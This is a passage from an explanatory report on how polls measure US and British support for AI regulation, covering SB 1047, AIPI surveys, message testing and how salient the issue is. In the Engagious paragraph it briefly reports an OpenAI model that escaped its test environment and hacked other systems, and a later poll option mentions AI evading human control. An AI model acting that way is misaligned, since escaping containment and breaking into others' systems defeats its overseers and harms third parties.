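The opening question described the bill's requirements, including audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It then gave opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry and harm open-source AI, followed by supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Respondents favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, with support at 68% among Democrats, 58% among independents and 53% among Republicans. AIPI's July question had given the opponents' argument last, including their charge that supporters were fear mongers, yet the bill's lead was about the same, so the order of the arguments probably made little difference.

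The lead shrank as the same voters read more:

| What voters considered | For the bill's side | Against | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description with a short case from each side | 62% | 25% | 37 points |
| Further arguments, including that long-term risks are a national matter | 54% | 28% | 26 points |
| Named supporters and opponents, with their reasons | 48% | 33% | 15 points |

The named supporters included Elon Musk, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the *Los Angeles Times* and a large union. The opponents included the Democrats Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco. Support was 18 points lower on this question than on the first among Democrats, but only six points lower among Republicans. This suggests that Pelosi and Breed influenced many Democrats. But this question also introduced a new argument, that the bill's burdens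 would fall hardest on startups, so the names may not explain the whole difference. The three questions also weren't exactly equivalent, since a voter can support a bill without agreeing more with its supporters than with its opponents.

AIPI based its headline, "2.5x More Voters", on the first result. In the last result, supporters outnumbered opponents by about 1.5 to 1. That ratio may better predict how the bill would have done in a public campaign, where voters hear who is on each side.

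Colson and Ball also asked who should regulate AI. If Congress did nothing, 47% wanted California to take the lead, while 34% wanted to leave the matter to the federal government. In an earlier Bold Decision poll, 51% favored federal policy and 25% favored state policy. These results are compatible, because a voter can prefer a national law and still want California to act if there isn't one.

These polls are more reliable on which side had more support than on the size of its majority. More Americans favoured a pause than opposed it in every version of the question. SB 1047 also kept its lead whenever pollsters gave both sides' arguments, even after they mentioned Pelosi. But the majority for slowing AI down disappeared once people could choose the current pace, and no poll known to have given voters both sides' arguments found 78% support for the bill. Bold Decision's finding that more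 people opposed the bill than supported it depended on a description that left out the bill's purpose.

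## Do the polls show real public demand?

Even when fairer wording still produces a majority, people dispute what that majority shows. A sponsor who reports that 70% of voters want something encourages politicians to think voters will reward them for providing it. Sceptics reply that people can agree with a proposal about AI without having thought about it before, caring much about it or ever acting on it.

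### Why agreement may mean little

Many respondents know little about the subject. The Program for Public Consultation (2024), a research group at the University of Maryland, found that 27% of Americans had heard "a lot" about developments in AI, while 25% had heard little or nothing. People who have heard almost nothing can still choose an answer to a question about licensing developers, and their answers count as much as anyone else's.

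Many voters in the Institute for Family Studies' first YouGov poll probably formed their view while reading the question. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill with a provision that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years. Americans were unaware of the provision at the time, according to Toscano and Bailey, but less than four weeks later, voters in their poll opposed it by three to one. That view may still have been sincere, since someone who generally wants states to make their own laws doesn't need to know much about AI to dislike the provision.

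New opinions are also easy to change. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on threats to humanity's survival, asked Americans about pausing the training of AI systems more advanced than GPT-4, then showed them media items and asked again. *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports that the share answering yes rose from 24% to 39%. Some of that rise may be politeness, because participants could probably guess which answer the researchers wanted.

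Respondents can also tell a pollster they favour slower AI without having to wait longer for a new medicine or accept that another country might take the lead. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. It also found that the prospect of China becoming the world leader in AI could soften support for limits, although rapid development remained a minority position.

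### Polls and message tests

Some critics object more to the sponsors' motives than to the answers. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, published two articles in 2023 called "The AI Panic Campaign". According to a summary by Ben's Bites, *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, she accused the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory of using surveys to learn which stories best convince people that AI will cause human extinction. The groups compared reactions by age, gender and politics, and found that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. In her account, the groups wanted to create a sense of emergency to win support for a moratorium and other severe restrictions.

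The Existential Risk Observatory has been open about testing how well news articles and videos raise public awareness of AI's risks. In its *Paper Summary*, it describes the surveys it ran for this purpose and calls educating the public about those risks "imperative". Whether this is public education or manipulation depends largely on whether the danger is real, which surveys of the public can't settle.

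Weiss-Blatt also wrote, in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, that organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good, had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI. Such funding could help explain why extinction became a prominent topic, but not why people chose particular answers once a pollster raised it. The article does not discuss polls.

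Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, made a narrower objection in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026). He writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public "to find whatever messages will turn people against AI". He worries that one-sided messages lead to harmful laws, and compares such messages with the fear of nuclear energy, which he blames for millions of premature deaths from air pollution.

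Ng was responding to a large British study, apparently a March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements. The Lab had said in a funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that it wanted to find at least three to five concerns and ways of presenting them that would make people more willing to join campaigns, and to give the results to campaigners and funders.

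Message testing differs from most of the polling that YouGov did for advocacy groups. A message test gives people different texts and compares the effects, so that a campaigner can choose the most persuasive one, while an opinion poll estimates how many people hold a view. Ng's letter does not mention the polls for AIPI or ControlAI, and neither of the groups that Weiss-Blatt named is known to have used YouGov. The criticism would also apply to an opinion poll if the client had put the message that tested as most persuasive into the question.

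Diffusion's *UK Compass* is a partial exception, because it combined a YouGov survey with tests of campaign messages. The polling firm Blue Rose Research mixed polling and message testing more thoroughly, though it did not use YouGov for its survey. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, accused the firm of using leading questions and false choices to find messages that would help Democratic candidates. But ITIF accepted that the public's anxieties about AI were not manufactured.

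In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious had conservative and liberal focus groups use a dial to record their reactions to messages about AI risk. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and leaving catastrophe until last. The sponsors of the 2023 YouGov polls did almost the opposite by focusing on extinction and superintelligence, which was a poor choice if they were picking topics for their power to alarm.

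### The sponsors' reply

Supporters of regulation answer that different pollsters keep getting the same result. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group that campaigns for regulation, collected polls from several firms. In one, Noble Predictive Insights found in April 2025 that 64% of registered voters wanted the government to regulate AI. Another, apparently by YouGov, asked about 40 industries, and AI was the one Americans were most eager to regulate. This is good evidence that acquiescence isn't the whole explanation, because a habit of agreeing would also raise support for regulating the other 39 industries.

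Similar results from several polls are less convincing when the polls ask the same questions. AIPI reports that in 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions with identical wording, and that the results "tracked closely". This suggests that AIPI's usual panels were not producing odd results, but it can't show that the questions were fair.

AIPI tried to meet the criticism of its wording in a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026, published in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It recruited respondents through Cint, a marketplace for opt-in panels, and not through YouGov. Instead of asking only whether voters liked regulation, it made them choose between rival policies, with "not sure" as an option:

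| Choice offered | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% | 14% |

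The first result is the least informative because few voters were likely to choose the alternative to standards. That alternative left all responsibility for illegal activity with users, while the standards option mentioned preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control. The last two rows are closer to what legislators argue about, and the majorities there were smaller but still large. Among voters aged 18 to 34, however, only 50% preferred required review.

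Support for a ban depended on the alternative offered. The two questions about a ban described a temporary one, lasting until research proved more powerful systems safe. Respondents preferred it to no regulation by 46 points, but only 21% chose it when they could have mandatory standards instead. The AI Policy Institute found the same pattern with local data centres, where support for a ban fell from 57% to 38% once the alternative included safety rules and protections for workers. The institute concluded that voters were mainly rejecting the absence of rules.

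AIPI's result bears on ControlAI's finding that 60% of British adults would prohibit smarter-than-human AI. Some of those who supported prohibition may have wanted strict control of any sort and been content with licensing. The comparison is loose, though, because AIPI's ban covered every system more powerful than today's, and its respondents were American. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it. That question used an agree-or-disagree format, which is more open to acquiescence, and offered no rival policy.

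### Surveys that these sponsors did not design

The strongest test of the sponsors' case is a University of Maryland study, because its respondents had to consider objections before deciding. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) reports that 1,202 adults read briefings on several proposals, rated arguments for and against each one, and then gave their final view. Experts from both sides had checked that the briefings were balanced and that the arguments were the strongest available.

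The main proposals concerned AI that makes decisions about people's lives, such as in hiring, banking or healthcare. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against regulating it convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation, while 77% to 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. In the end, 79% wanted such programs to pass a government test before use, and 78% wanted the government to be able to audit programs already in use.

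Both parties to the dispute can use these figures. Most respondents found each side's arguments convincing, so a pollster who presented only one side could get a majority to agree with it. But after considering both sides, the same people favoured regulation by a wide margin. Support had also barely changed since the spring of 2024, when 81% wanted testing and 77% wanted audits. Because a large majority still favoured regulation after 20 minutes of reading, their support is hard to dismiss as a reflexive answer.

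The study was also limited by its use of opt-in panels, including Cint, and its questionnaire (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) may have made respondents cautious by introducing the subject as policies to "address concerns" about AI. The final questions did not cover extinction, a pause or superintelligence. The closest was about a treaty to ban weapons that fire on targets without human control, which 74% supported, down from 81% in 2024. The study is therefore much stronger evidence of public demand for the sponsors' proposals on testing and audits than for their most ambitious ones.

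Two other surveys avoid the opt-in problem by using probability panels, whose organisers choose people at random and invite them to join. In Britain, NatCen, a social research organisation, collected the data for the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes' tracking survey. In that survey, 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, which is milder than demanding a new law.

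In the United States, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 65% of respondents thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 42% expected a negative one. The centre put its main AI questions to 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and to 1,320 in June and July, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These figures make it unlikely that YouGov's panel or the advocacy groups' wording created the general wish for more regulation, but they don't show which regulation people want.

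Surveys from different years are also difficult to compare. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review by an AI governance research organisation, notes that AI is a varied and shifting concept. Someone who supported regulating "AI" in 2023 may have been thinking of a chatbot that wrote school essays, while someone who supported it in 2026 may have been thinking of a program that broke into other companies' computers.

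### How much does the issue matter to people?

The sponsors' case is weakest on salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people compared with others. In June 2026, a poll by The Argument, an American magazine, found that 27% of respondents thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Even if everyone in that 6% thought extinction was likely, more than three quarters of the people who thought so did not put AI in their top two.

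This may be because some people think the danger is far off, or doubt that any politician can do anything about it. Others may have ticked "likely" without believing it the way they believe their rent will go up. It would be strange for someone who really expected AI to kill everyone soon to care more about petrol prices, so the result is a reason not to take answers about extinction at face value.

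Questions about a single issue don't show how people rank it against others, because respondents can call many issues important but can put only two in their top two. In the May survey that compared known threats with unknown ones, AIPI also asked how important regulating AI was. "Extremely important" and "somewhat important" each got 37%, and only 14% called it not very or not at all important.

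Asking about extinction without suggesting any causes gives a similarly low figure for AI. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked people in Britain to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They estimated that 9% of adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics, and 10% for natural disasters. YouGov's American polls, which named AI in the question, had found 46% concerned. Although the 9% leaves out people who take the risk seriously but would rank AI fourth or lower, it suggests that few people had thought of AI as a cause of extinction before a pollster mentioned it.

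Warnings about extinction also do little to make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilised them least, while jobs and children mobilised them most. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives. Social Change Lab got a similar result when it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The same article notes that PauseAI's biggest protest up to then, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people.

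Weiss-Blatt's newsletter headlined its coverage of that trial with the claim that the public "Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings", as listed in Reletter's *AI PANIC*. "Mobilized" is fair, but people can be concerned without joining a campaign. Social Change Lab started from that distinction in its proposal, which accepted that majorities were concerned and supported stronger regulation, and described a "mobilization gap" between that concern and action.

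The sponsors can fairly reply that a preference can be real even if few voters consider the issue a priority. Almost nobody names lift safety as a top political issue, yet most people would object if a government stopped inspecting lifts. On many technical subjects, voters expect officials to act without being pressed. But this defence gives up part of the original claim, because it accepts that politicians can expect most voters to approve if they regulate AI but few to notice if they do nothing. That matters a great deal when an industry is lobbying hard against a bill.

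The issue may have become more salient since The Argument's poll. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), an Anthropic researcher's resignation post set off an online panic in September 2026, as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. Such attention can fade quickly, and a figure from June is too early to show whether it did.

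Several sponsors claim that AI affects votes. Diffusion describes British views on AI as "increasingly shaping how people vote". In January 2024, AIPI found that 76% of American voters would prefer a local candidate who supported regulating AI, according to Public Citizen. The Institute for Family Studies reported in January 2026 that most Americans were willing to vote against candidates based on their position on AI. These claims rest on what people told pollsters about themselves, often in answer to questions that singled out AI, whereas real candidates also differ on abortion, taxes and immigration, and most voters have a party. In June 2026, AIPI asked respondents for a prediction instead, and 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue. It is not yet known whether AI changed any votes in the midterm elections that November.
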